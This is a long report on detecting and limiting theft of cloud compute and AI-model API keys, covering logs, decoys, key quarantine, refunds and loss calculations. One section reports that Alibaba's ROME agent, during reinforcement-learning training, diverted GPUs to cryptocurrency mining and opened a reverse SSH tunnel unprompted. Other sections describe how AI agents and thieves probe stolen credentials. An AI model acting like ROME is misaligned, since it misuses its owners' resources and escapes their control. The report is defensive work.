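Many companies divide their cloud bill by tags, which are labels such as "team: vision" attached to machines and other resources. A thief has little reason to add a tag, so if each team watches only the costs under its own tag, nobody will notice the thief's machines. The company should track untagged costs separately and investigate any untagged GPU. An intruder who has looked around the account can copy a real team's tag, so a tag doesn't prove that a machine is legitimate.

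Legitimate costs can lack tags too. Azure doesn't automatically apply a resource group's tags to the resources in it, and some resources don't support tags. In Google Cloud, a resource's tag may take an hour to reach the billing export, so a machine that runs for less than an hour may appear there without its tag. Adding a missing tag later doesn't correct the old records at either provider.

Model calls are harder to attribute because there is no machine to tag. According to AWS, when several teams call models from the same AWS account, their Bedrock costs appear as a single line. Customers can now include the principal that made the calls in the export. They have to select this option when creating the export, and it increases the number of rows, according to AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation*.

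Separating costs by principal makes small thefts much easier to see. A theft of $900 is hard to notice in a $4,000 total, but it stands out if the stolen key belongs to a chatbot that normally spends $50 a day. Tracking each principal separately also produces more false alarms, which is another reason to set a minimum dollar amount for alerts.

None of this helps if the chatbot, three researchers and a thief all use the same key, because the billing record attributes all their calls to one principal. The company can see that its costs have risen but not who is responsible. Giving each application its own credential solves most of the problem. For the rest, the company has to look for differences between requests in the activity log. AWS (2026) has begun to connect billing data to the activity log automatically. When a customer investigates a cost anomaly, an AI tool determines whether usage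 or price has changed and searches CloudTrail for the activity behind a rise in usage.

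## Tracing and catching misuse in activity logs

When a thief tests a stolen key with free requests, those requests never appear in the billing records, but the provider's activity log can record them within minutes. A security team that watches the log could therefore catch the thief before the first expensive call.

### What the logs record by default

AWS CloudTrail records machine launches, new users and keys, quota requests and ordinary Bedrock calls by default. Customers can search the past 90 days of these events, one region at a time. To keep events longer, or to collect those from every region in one place, customers must set up a trail, which is a continuing copy of the log.

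An investigator can easily miss model calls in CloudTrail. AWS classes them as read-only because they change nothing in the account, so a search limited to changes excludes them. Each entry includes the model's name but not the prompt.

Google Cloud and Azure record less about model calls by default:

| Activity | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine launches | On, searchable for 90 days | On, kept for 400 days | On, kept for 90 days |
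| Model calls | On for ordinary Bedrock calls | Off until the owner turns on data access logs | Off until the owner turns on diagnostic logs |
| Prompts and replies | Off | Off | Off; a gateway or the application can record them |

CloudTrail entries usually arrive about five minutes after the request, although AWS doesn't guarantee this. In the $1 million theft, five minutes of stolen compute cost about $10,000.

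The default log is free to search, but some activity costs extra to record. AWS classifies reading or deleting an individual stored file as a "data event", which it doesn't record by default. At AWS's long-standing list price of 10 cents per 100,000 events, recording a training job that reads a billion small files would add $1,000 to the bill. A company can reduce the cost by recording data events only for storage that holds credentials, customer data or model weights.

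### Logs of prompts and replies

Bedrock can also log the full text of prompts and replies, with token counts. The owner has to turn this on separately in each region, so a thief who moves to an unused region may escape it.

Storing the log costs little compared with the usage it records. A million tokens of English text takes up about four megabytes, which would cost a fifth of a cent to store at an assumed 50 cents a gigabyte. The same tokens cost at least $3 to process with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

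The privacy burden is much heavier, because the log becomes a second copy of whatever customers and staff type, which may include medical details, unreleased plans, passwords and keys. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* describes a rule that searches prompts and replies for AWS keys, and warns that anyone who sends a secret to a model also exposes it in the log. A company that turns on full logging needs to delete old entries and restrict who can read the log. It can instead log only token counts and other details, without the text, and still trace most thefts.

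Logged prompts and replies mainly help to show what a thief wanted. The security company Permiso captured them in full from one Bedrock theft, and its *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that the thief was running a sexual role-playing chat service on the victim's account. Prompt logging may also deter some thieves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* reports that they check whether it is on and start calling models if it is off. CloudTrail records that check.

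### How thieves test a key for Bedrock

The most detailed account of these tests comes from McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, published by Datadog Security Labs. McCloskey analysed two scripts found on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. Both scripts work through lists of stolen AWS credentials. A defender would see roughly this sequence in the log:

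1. a request for the identity of the key's owner
2. requests for the list of available models, in several regions
3. a one-word prompt to a small, cheap model, with the reply limited to four tokens
4. in one of the scripts, an optional request for the account's promotional credits.

The prompt costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so it won't trigger a billing alert. The credit check may help a thief find accounts whose owners won't notice the charges for weeks. Other tools that McCloskey examined test the model with a different Bedrock call, so a detection rule should cover both `Converse` and `InvokeModel`.

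AWS has an extra requirement for Claude models: it refuses calls to them until the customer has submitted a form describing the intended use, either for one account or for the whole organisation. If a company submits the form only for the accounts that need Claude, calls from its other accounts stay blocked, and an unexpected submission from one of those accounts is a strong sign of theft.

The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for part of this sequence. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* alerts when one long-term key lists the models and then calls one within 15 minutes. A developer's tool that fetches the model list at startup could also trigger it. The rule would have missed the thief on hrbrmstr's decoy servers, who used temporary credentials and apparently called a model without listing them first.

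Even the identity check is an unreliable sign. Almost every bot in the Stony Brook experiment made one, but the security company Entro didn't see any in its own test with exposed keys. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes one thief who began by checking how much the account was spending. An alert for any principal that calls a model for the first time is simpler and doesn't depend on the order of the thief's requests, but it won't catch a thief who steals the key of an application that already calls models.

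### Refusals and gaps in the AntiFox intrusions

Thieves who don't know what a credential can do often make many requests that fail. The security company Arctic Wolf found this pattern in several intrusions from servers that ran AntiFox, the offshoot of ARTEX. *Ваш «аудитор безопасности» может работать на хакеров* ("Your 'security auditor' may be working for hackers") (Antipov, 2026) describes one case in which an operator tried several identities in about 30 minutes and sent hundreds of requests to AWS services. AWS refused most of them, but the operator still read secrets used by live systems.

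An alert on the number of refused requests could have fired during that half-hour. Arctic Wolf also lists more specific signs, including a request that succeeds after many refusals and a request to list secrets followed by requests to read them. A secrets store may hold OpenAI or Anthropic keys, and the thief's later use of those keys won't appear in CloudTrail.

eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) points to gaps in CloudTrail as a problem for anyone trying to detect these attacks. Stored files are probably the most important gap. In another of Arctic Wolf's cases, someone with valid credentials could read, copy and delete files in the victim's storage. CloudTrail records reads of the secrets store by default, but it records reads of individual files only if the owner has turned on data events. Arctic Wolf's advice, as TechRadar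 reports it, includes turning on detailed logging of access and changes to stored data. Without it, a victim may never learn whether the thief opened a file that contained more keys.

Arctic Wolf linked the servers to AntiFox through control panels left open to the internet. Antipov notes that this link doesn't prove an AI agent sent every request. A human operator could have sent some of them.

The speed of requests can be another clue. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion with a tool called CyberStrikeAI in which requests arrived every 2.5 milliseconds on average, faster than anyone could type. But ordinary deployment software also sends requests in bursts, so an alert based only on speed would produce many false alarms. The intrusion involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days, so defenders had much longer to notice it than the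 speed of the burst suggests.

### Decoy credentials

Decoys avoid much of this guesswork. A company can create an AWS key that no employee or program needs, leave it where a thief would look, and set an alert for any request that uses it. The key needs no permissions, because AWS logs refused requests too.

The credentials on hrbrmstr's decoy servers were of this kind, and a thief tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds. AWS refused all 19 model calls that followed the first theft, because the decoy's policy denied everything. Another thief used the stolen credentials to try email and text-message services, making 34 calls in one second. On 3 September, the decoy credential triggered an alert when a machine in Brussels used it to call a model. The decoy servers' logs had no record of that machine and had missed the theft.

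Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published in November 2026, describes 59 runs of AntiFox in a copy of an AWS environment. In each run, the agents had limited permissions and a goal such as reaching protected data, and they touched a decoy every time. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes with five of the six AI models tested and 12 minutes 36 seconds with the sixth, GPT-6 Astra. Tracebit sells decoys and also supplied the credentials for hrbrmstr's test, so the two studies are not independent.

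A perfect score in 59 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Tracebit also built the environment and chose where to put the decoys, and the result could be worse in a real company, where a few decoys sit among thousands of real resources. But an alert from a decoy is much easier to act on than an ordinary log. Tracebit cites an intrusion investigated by Google in which one ARTEX agent produced 240 log events, which someone would have had to separate from all the other activity that hour.

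The alert leaves defenders little time to respond to a fast attack. With GPT-5.6 Cyber, the median first touch came after about 90 seconds, and the only successful run reached its goal after 12 minutes. With GLM-5.3, five of nine runs succeeded, after a median of 48 minutes. Overall, agents reached a goal in 11 of the 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without decoys or traps. That improvement came from nine traps designed to mislead the agents, including a fake security report that described vulnerable resources as decoys, so ordinary decoy keys might not slow an attack at all.

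Decoys are most useful against thieves who search. A thief whose leaked key can already call models has no need to search and may never touch a decoy.

### From a charge to a leaked key

Suppose that on Tuesday a billing alert reports $900 for Claude Opus 4.7 input tokens in Ohio, used between 02:00 and 05:00 on Monday. The company normally uses only Claude Sonnet, in Virginia. An investigator can trace the charge in four steps:

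1. Search the Ohio log for those hours, including read-only events. It contains 1,500 calls to Opus, all by a user called `report-builder`, which normally only reads files from one storage folder.
2. Open one of the entries. It gives the identifier of the access key, which isn't secret, and a source address that belongs to a hosting company.
3. Search every region for the same identifier and address. The key's first request from outside the company's network was an identity check at 23:10 on Sunday. The same address also used a key belonging to another user, so the company now has two keys to cancel.
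4. Search the company's code, build logs and container images for the first key's identifier. It turns up in an image that a developer published at 23:09 on Sunday.

The investigator should also check that the calls account for the whole charge. If the Bedrock log shows that they averaged 120,000 input tokens:

1,500 × 120,000 = 180 million tokens

180 × $5 per million = $900.

If the total came to only $600, some other principal would have made the remaining calls.

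Datadog advises asking the user whether they made a suspicious Bedrock call, then checking the user's other actions and other traffic from the same address. If the thief used a Bedrock API key, the principal shows which kind. Wiz explains that long-term keys appear as users and short-term keys as roles. If the thief took temporary credentials from a rented machine, the session name normally contains the machine's identifier, so the investigator knows where to look for the break-in.

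The source address helps link requests to each other but seldom identifies the thief, because it may belong to a relay or a rented machine. The thief on hrbrmstr's decoy servers used six Google Cloud machines in six days, so blocking one address would have achieved little.

### The order of containment

The company doesn't need to finish the investigation before it acts. Once it knows which credential the thief is using, it should work in this order:

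1. Disable the credential. This stops most LLMjacking at once. Disabling a key is safer than deleting it, because the company can turn it back on if the alert was a mistake.
2. End its live sessions. A thief may have used the key to obtain temporary credentials that still work. AWS can refuse every session of a role that started before a chosen time. For a user, the company can attach a policy that denies everything. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* recommends looking for `GetFederationToken`, a request that creates such a session, when it carries powerful permissions.
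3. Look for keys and accounts that the thief created. The company should check everything that the stolen credential and its source address did, including new passwords, changes to the staff login system and roles edited to trust outsiders. It should then repeat the first two steps for each new credential.
4. Stop resources in every region. The company should remove auto-scaling groups before the machines in them. It should also check containers and training jobs, and copy the disks of any machines it wants to examine later.

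If the company stops the machines first, a thief whose credential still works can launch more. If several people are available, one can start stopping the machines as soon as the credential is disabled. If the theft is fast or confusing, the company can also attach an SCP that blocks everyone except its response team from acting in the account. This restricts any users the thief has created, but it also interrupts the company's own work.

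Some users are easy to miss in the third step. When someone creates a long-term Bedrock API key through the AWS website, AWS also creates a user whose name starts with `BedrockAPIKey-`, and it doesn't delete that user automatically. Elastic's *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User* treats any access key or password added to that user as suspicious. PyPI's *bedrock keys security*, the page for a tool that finds such users, warns that a thief who adds either one can get back in after the Bedrock key has expired.

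The company should also find out which secrets the thief read and replace them. Otherwise a theft that has ended on AWS may continue on the company's OpenAI account.

### Theft by insiders

An employee who mines cryptocurrency on the company's GPUs may look normal in the activity log, because the employee uses an approved role and machine type in the usual region, from the office network. The employee may lie if asked, so an investigator should compare the logged activity with the record of planned training runs or ask the project's supervisor.

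The better evidence of mining comes from the machines and the network. AWS's GuardDuty checks network traffic and the domain names that machines look up, and can run a small monitoring program on the machines. AWS says such measures can cut the time to detect mining from days or weeks to minutes, but gives no supporting data. AWS's terms require written approval for mining, so a machine-learning team is unlikely to have an innocent reason for connecting to a mining pool.

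Personal use of hosted models is harder to prove, because an employee who sells access through a work credential sends the same kinds of request as one who does legitimate research. If each person has a separate credential, the company can at least see whose use has grown. Prompt logs could settle whether that use is legitimate, but they would also let the company read everyone else's prompts.

### The ROME incident

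Software with legitimate access can also misuse it. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes how the agent diverted GPUs from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. The developers were training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. ROME could run code and use other tools during these tasks.

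Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall sent alerts about attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times in different training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic matched particular episodes in which the agent had run code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. In one episode it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that lets an outside computer reach a machine behind a firewall.

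According to *Let It Flow*, none of the tasks included instructions to mine or set up a tunnel. The report is a first-hand account, and its evidence is stronger than the firewall alerts alone because the team matched the alerts to the agent's recorded actions. But it doesn't give the number of GPU-hours the agent diverted or their cost, and the developers were investigating their own system.

An activity log of machine launches would probably have shown nothing unusual, because Alibaba itself had started the GPUs for training. Billing data would have helped little, since a GPU costs the same whether it is training a model or mining. The firewall revealed the mining because the agent had to connect to outside networks, and the team could trace the mining only because they had kept timestamped records of the agent's actions in each episode.

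## Making the cloud provider responsible: safe defaults, key quarantine and refunds

Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected ROME's mining before the team training the model knew about it. Supporters of the fourth view think providers can usually detect theft before their customers do. A provider has to count tokens and machines as customers use them to enforce its quotas, so it can see a theft hours before the customer's billing data arrives. It can also compare activity across customers. If one machine tests keys from 50 companies in an hour, the provider sees all 50 requests, while each company sees only one odd request.

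The provider also chooses the defaults, which small customers without security staff may never change. Truffle Security could read the budget settings of 2,754 accounts with leaked keys, and only 262 of them (9.5%) had any budget alert. People who leave working keys in public are probably less careful than most, but they are also the people a safe default would help. The provider charges the same price for stolen tokens as for legitimate ones, so its revenue rises when a customer pays for a theft.

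Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares an API key to a credit card number, because whoever gets hold of it can run up charges for the owner. The comparison supports making cloud providers responsible for theft. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, a protection that the owner of a stolen API key doesn't have. Banks and shops therefore bear most of the cost of card fraud and have good reason to block a suspicious purchase within seconds.

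Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions a developer who was charged $82,000 within 48 hours after a thief took a Gemini key. The charges averaged about $28 a minute, while the developer's normal bill was $180. If Google had paused the key when charges reached ten times the normal bill and asked the owner to confirm the use, the theft would have ended after about an hour, at $1,800.

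### What only the customer knows

The providers reply that they can see how much a customer uses but not why. A research team that rents 16 GPUs after months of renting none looks the same to them as a thief doing the same. A small company's application can also become popular overnight, and a provider that paused the company's key when its bill reached ten times the normal amount would shut the application down just as it was succeeding.

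Customers also decide where to keep their keys. AWS cannot remove a key from a container image that a customer's developer has published. If providers refunded every theft, customers would have less reason to be careful. A dishonest customer could also use $50,000 of computing and blame a thief. OpenAI calls security "a shared responsibility", and AWS gave a similar answer in Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*.

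These arguments are strong when a thief has quietly copied a key from a server, because the provider can then judge only by how the key is used. They are much weaker once a key that can spend money is on a public website. Hardly any customer wants strangers to use such a key, so the provider can act without knowing anything about the customer's business.

### Searching public code for keys

Providers already act on many public leaks. A provider's keys usually follow a recognisable pattern, so a program can search for them. GitHub searches public code for Anthropic's keys and forwards any it finds to Anthropic, which cancels them and notifies the owners (GitHub, 2024). Companies that pay for GitHub's security product can also block such keys from entering their private code.

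OpenAI searches more widely and immediately disables any key it finds on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. Google blocks leaked keys from using Gemini. None of these companies finds every leak, so projects such as KeyDrop, the subject of the Consumer Reports article, also search the web for exposed keys. AWS takes reports from such researchers by email, and Microsoft through a web portal.

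Thieves tried most keys in the Stony Brook experiment within minutes, so scanning cannot always find a leaked key before they use it. But a provider that cancels the key soon after thieves first test it can still prevent most of the loss.

Cancelling a key also stops the owner's software. In *API key disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a staff member defends the practice but concedes that customers can find it frustrating. *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, on Google's forum, describes a worse case. A developer deleted a leaked Gemini key but could no longer create new projects, or create Google's older type of key in any project. Testers were due to try the developer's app that day.

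### What AWS's quarantine blocks

To avoid this kind of disruption, AWS leaves an exposed access key working but attaches what it calls a quarantine policy to the user who owns the key. It then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice in the customer's AWS dashboard.

The quarantine policy is a list of denied actions, which AWS (2024) publishes in full and last edited in March 2026. Suppose that the leaked key belongs to an administrator:

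| Action with the quarantined key | Does the policy deny it? |
|---|---|
| Launch or start a rented machine | Yes |
| Call a model through Bedrock's older endpoint | Yes |
| Create a user or an access key | Yes |
| Pass a role to a machine | Yes |
| Take on another role in the account | No |
| Call a model through Bedrock's newer endpoint | No |
| Create a long-term Bedrock key for another user | No |
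| Enlarge an existing auto-scaling group | No |
| Run commands on a machine that is already running | No |
| Switch off CloudTrail | No |

The most serious gap is probably that the quarantine applies to the user but not to roles the user can take on. If the account has a deployment role that trusts this user, the thief can switch to that role and launch GPU machines. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS costs, pointed out this gap in The Register, along with the ones for running commands and for CloudTrail. The policy stops a thief from searching CloudTrail's activity log but not from turning it off. Quinn adds that a thief could fill the account's storage with files and lock them so that even AWS could not remove them without deleting the whole account. The Next Web notes that this is one specialist's reading of the policy and not a demonstrated attack.

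AWS has expanded its key quarantine policy as thieves have changed their methods. It added more actions to the policy in autumn 2024 (Clark, 2024, *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*). But like any blocklist, the policy can lag behind new services, and the March 2026 version lists none of the actions for Bedrock's newer endpoint.

AWS can attach the policy only to users, groups and roles, so it can't restrict the many leaked keys that belong to root users.

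The quarantine is also more disruptive than AWS suggests. It denies calls to models and the reading of stored files, so an application that uses the key for either will fail immediately. That weakens the case for leaving the key's other permissions in place.

### Years after the warning

Many owners ignore the warning. In August 2026, Truffle Security found AWS's quarantine policy on 929 (12%) of the 7,590 ordinary users whose leaked keys still worked. The true share may be higher, because Truffle could read only some of those users' policies. It found the first version of the policy, which AWS stopped using in 2023, on 112 users. AWS had therefore warned those owners at least three years earlier, and nobody had cancelled the keys.

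Other kinds of secret stay valid just as long. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, according to CIO Influence (2026). Both companies' figures count only secrets that still worked when first found, so they leave out those revoked before then.

In *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), an AWS spokesperson said the company notifies owners and quarantines keys without disrupting customers. Most of the accounts Truffle Security examined were nearly idle, so there was little to disrupt. However, nine had spent more than $10,000 in July 2026, and disabling a key in one of those could stop a business from operating.

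AWS could keep the current quarantine for busy accounts, but disable the key completely if the owner of an almost idle account has not replied within, say, 90 days. An owner who responded later could switch the key back on.

### The Google keys that gained access to Gemini

Most arguments about responsibility assume that the customer made the first mistake. In one case from 2026 many customers had followed the provider's instructions. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by Truffle Security, explains that Google had told developers for more than a decade that certain API keys were not secret. The keys identified a project for billing, and Google's instructions for its Maps service told developers to paste them into the public code of a web page. The keys became dangerous in three steps:

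1. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it on the company's website.
2. Years later, a colleague turns on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, perhaps to try out an idea.
3. The map key can now call Gemini at the company's expense, and Google sends no warning.

Anyone who viewed the page's code could copy the key. A customer could have restricted the key to Maps, but Google created new keys without restrictions by default.

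Truffle Security searched an archive of web pages collected in November 2025 and found 2,863 working Google API keys that had access to Gemini. The owners included banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026) reports that another security company, Quokka, scanned 250,000 apps and found more than 35,000 different Google API keys. Each of these keys would have worked with Gemini only if someone had turned Gemini on in the same project and left the key unrestricted.

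Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google reversed its position in early December, after the researchers showed that the company's own keys were affected, and soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. But the underlying design was still in place when Truffle Security published its findings in February.

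Developers then began sending Truffle Security their bills. A small business owner in Canada reported a $10,000 charge, and another developer reported one of $1 million. Truffle Security also cites the $82,000 theft, which the victim had described on Reddit. These are the victims' own figures, and some of the keys may have been ordinary Gemini keys that leaked in other ways.

Google changed the design in stages. On 7 May 2026 it blocked unrestricted keys that nobody had used for a long time. From 19 June, 210 days after the first report, Gemini rejected all unrestricted keys of the old type. Google planned to reject every old-type key from September. The replacement keys, called auth keys, work only with Gemini by default, and each belongs to a service account, so a company can control what each key may do. Google also says it can stop leaked auth keys quickly. However, Google Cloud leaves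 requests made with these keys out of its usage figures for service accounts, so a company can't use those figures to spot a thief.

Google has since changed another default. Many mobile apps call Gemini through Firebase, and from 2 November 2026 Firebase rejects these calls unless it can verify that they come from the genuine app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) notes that this also blocks older versions of legitimate apps that never included the check. Developers can delay the change until as late as 21 January 2027, which gives them time to update their apps but leaves them exposed in the meantime.

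This case is the best evidence for the fourth view. Customers had no reason to look for keys that Google had told them to publish. Google knew which keys could reach Gemini and could have required each owner's consent before extending their access. The case also shows that a provider can set safer defaults without knowing a customer's business, because a key made for a map almost never needs access to a language model.

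### Who pays

The contracts put most of the risk on the customer. The AWS Customer Agreement has long made customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, except where AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. AWS goes further in the notice it sends when a key leaks. In one reproduced in *aws compromised key quarantine v2* (mangchhe, 2024), AWS tells the customer that the exposure "violates the AWS Customer Agreement or other agreements". A victim who asks for a refund therefore usually depends on the provider's goodwill.

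Published accounts tend to give the size of the bill rather than what the victim finally paid, and the two can be very different. A thief ran up about $600,000 with a key stolen from METR, a non-profit, but METR was not paying for the tokens, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The thief used up credits, so the cost probably fell on whoever had provided them. Nobody noticed for weeks, which fits the providers' worry that customers who don't pay will watch less closely, although a single case isn't enough to establish it.

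Sometimes neither the customer nor the model provider is at fault. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, disclosed in November 2026 that thieves had stolen its customers' AI keys. TechRadar's *Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges* reports that the thieves exploited a previously unknown flaw in the system Railway uses to build those applications. The customers had given Railway only the keys their software needed. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports that at least some of them are due refunds.

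Google offers something closer to insurance, but only against cryptomining. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, a customer can claim credits for mining that Google's security service failed to detect. The programme has several conditions:

- The mining must have taken place on machines rented through Compute Engine.
- The customer must already pay for the Premium or Enterprise tier of the security service and follow a list of recommended practices, set out in Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*.
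- The customer must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack.
- Google gives each customer at most $1 million in credits in any 12 months.

A customer who relies on the monthly bill to spot theft can miss the 30-day limit for claims. Suppose a thief starts 20 mining machines on 3 March, at the assumed total of $800 an hour, and the company first notices them on its bill in the second week of April. The charges for the first 30 days come to $576,000, well within the programme's financial limit, but the deadline to claim was 2 April. A customer who missed a warning from Google also gets nothing from the programme.

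SecurityWeek reports that Google said at the launch that the programme "puts our skin in the game". That is true for mining, because Google pays when its own detector fails. The programme doesn't cover stolen model use, where losses are now much larger, so the $1 million theft described earlier would not have qualified. A similar promise for stolen model use would give a provider a reason to improve its detection. The provider could cover only the charges a thief runs up after the provider's own scanner has found the key. Customers would still pay for any earlier use, which would give them a reason to protect their keys.

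### Suing the sellers

A provider can also go after the people who sell stolen access, which a single victim could hardly do alone. Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services such as Azure OpenAI, and resold the access. The network also made tools to bypass the services' safety rules. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one of them controlled both the code for a tool called de3u and a supply of stolen Azure keys.

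A US court granted a temporary restraining order and an injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the network. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, the seizure helped Microsoft investigate further, and some members of the group began to blame each other. Others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad.

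The lawsuit disrupted one group but did not end the market. More than a year after the seizure, Jet Night was selling cut-price access to models.

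## Do alerts come in time, and do strict limits cost too much?

Supporters of fixed limits doubt that an alert can reach anyone before the money is gone, while supporters of detection doubt that researchers can work under limits tight enough to matter. An invented company can help test both doubts. It has a ten-person research unit that trains models and tries out new ones, and a live product, a paid chatbot that calls a single hosted model day and night. The research unit and the chatbot have separate cloud accounts. Every figure for this company is an assumption unless the text names a source.

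### The most a thief can cost

Heaton suggests that owners ask their technical staff how much the company could owe this month if something went wrong, and what would stop the charges. For a theft, the answer depends on five quantities:

- q, the burn rate in dollars a minute
- d, the detection delay, from the first stolen use to the alert
- s, the response time, from the alert until the stolen use ends
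- C, the money left under the spending cap when the theft begins
- e, the enforcement delay, from reaching the cap to the moment it takes effect.

If somebody answers the alert, the theft lasts d + s minutes. If nobody does, the thief spends the C dollars and then carries on for another e minutes. Whichever happens first limits the loss:

loss ≤ the smaller of q × (d + s) and C + q × e

The real loss may be lower, because the thief may not always spend at the full rate and the company's own work uses part of C. The formula covers one cap period.

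At $2,000 a minute, the average rate in the $1 million theft, an alert alone gives these results:

$2,000 × 1,440 minutes = $2.88 million if the theft lasts 24 hours

$2,000 × 15 minutes = $30,000 if it lasts 15 minutes.

Most billing alerts take hours, and even Google's early detector needs 20 to 40 minutes, so ending a theft within 15 minutes would take an alert from the activity log and a very quick response. Now suppose that quotas and narrow permissions hold the thief to $50 a minute. A 24-hour theft then costs $72,000. If the company also has $5,000 left under a cap that takes effect in ten minutes, the most it can lose is:

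$5,000 + $50 × 10 = $5,500.

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay for spending caps in AI Studio at roughly ten minutes.

### How long the responder has

An alert saves money only if somebody ends the theft before the cap would have ended it. Setting the two sides of the formula equal gives the deadline:

d + s = e + C ÷ q

At $50 a minute, the deadline is 10 + 100 = 110 minutes after the theft begins. If the alert arrives after 30 minutes, the person on duty has 80 minutes left to wake up, find the stolen key and disable it. At $2,000 a minute, the deadline is 12.5 minutes, and the cap takes effect long before the alert arrives.

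So whether a security team is fast enough depends heavily on quotas that the team may not control. Quotas also affect whether the warnings that come with a spending cap arrive early enough. Google Cloud notifies billing administrators and project owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget. If a thief spends $50 a minute against an unused $5,000 cap, spending reaches half the cap 50 minutes before it reaches the full amount. At $2,000 a minute, the gap is 75 seconds.

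### Removing one control at a time

Suppose the research unit has all the controls described so far: a ceiling of $50 a minute, $5,000 left under the cap, a ten-minute enforcement delay and an alert after 30 minutes. On a weekday, somebody ends the theft an hour after the alert. For the weekend, take Heaton's example of an email that arrives at midnight on Saturday and goes unread until Monday, and assume the theft is stopped at 9 a.m. that day, 33 hours after the alert.

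| Controls | Most the company can lose, weekday | Most the company can lose, weekend |
|---|---|---|
| All in place | $4,500 | $5,500 |
| No quotas or narrow permissions | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| No cap | $4,500 | $100,500 |
| No alert | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| No cap, quotas or narrow permissions | $180,000 | $4,020,000 |

Removing the cap makes no difference on a weekday, so a company that tested its defences only in office hours could conclude that it didn't need one.

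The table understates the alert's value by putting the cost of removing it at no more than $1,000. A cap blocks further use without showing which key the thief has, so the thief can start again when somebody lifts the cap or the next month begins. The table's figures also hold only if the cap covers everything in the account, and Google's caps leave out rented machines. If the GPU quota allows two machines at $40 an hour each, a thief could spend $80 an hour outside the cap. That comes to $2,680 over the weekend, but $57,600 over a 30-day month if no alert arrives.

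The live product depends more on the alert. The chatbot normally costs $2,000 a day, and the company sets a daily cap of $20,000 so that a busy day won't stop the service. With the same $50 ceiling, a prompt response to the alert limits the loss to $4,500. Without an alert, the company may not notice a problem until the chatbot fails, after $20,500 has been spent.

The table lists quotas and permissions together because neither is enough to limit the rate of spending alone. A low quota on the chatbot's model is little help if the chatbot's key can also call every other model at the default quota. AWS's default quota for Claude Opus 4.7 allows $150 of use a minute in one region, so 14 quotas of that size would allow more than $2,000 a minute. A key that can call only one model is still expensive to lose if that model's quota is very high.

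Organisation-wide rules don't appear in the formula, but they can stop an intruder with administrator rights from raising the quota, lifting the cap or deleting the alert during a theft. A company that lets every administrator change these settings should calculate its loss as if it had none of them.

The activity log shortens both d and s because it can show a thief's first test of a key and it identifies the key the responder has to disable.

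### Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes

AWS's report of 3 December 2026 shows how little time people may have to respond to an AI agent. The intruder on AWS's decoy server took 94 actions in 12 minutes 42 seconds. Antipov adds that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart. The longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and came when the intruder changed tactics.

AWS's activity log usually takes five minutes to deliver an entry, and at the average pace the intruder would have performed about 37 actions in that time. Someone alerted at that point would have had less than eight minutes to understand the alert and act before the run ended. Few people could do that, even if they were awake and at their desks.

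The intruder's actions also affect the response time. Besides scheduling jobs to keep its access, it requested an API key for Bedrock and tried five ways of moving data out, switching when one failed, according to Faisal. In a real account, the responder would have had to disable the first credential and also find and remove the jobs and the Bedrock key, and s in the formula runs until the last of these is gone. A permission policy that forbids creating keys would block that step and so shorten the response.

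AWS has only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent. It reasons that a person would have taken longer to understand unfamiliar tools and that a fixed script would not normally know how to use them, but concedes that a carefully written script could be as fast. The distinction makes little difference to the defender. Decoys are easier to exploit than most real accounts, but the eight-minute intrusion that Brucato and Clark described was just as fast.

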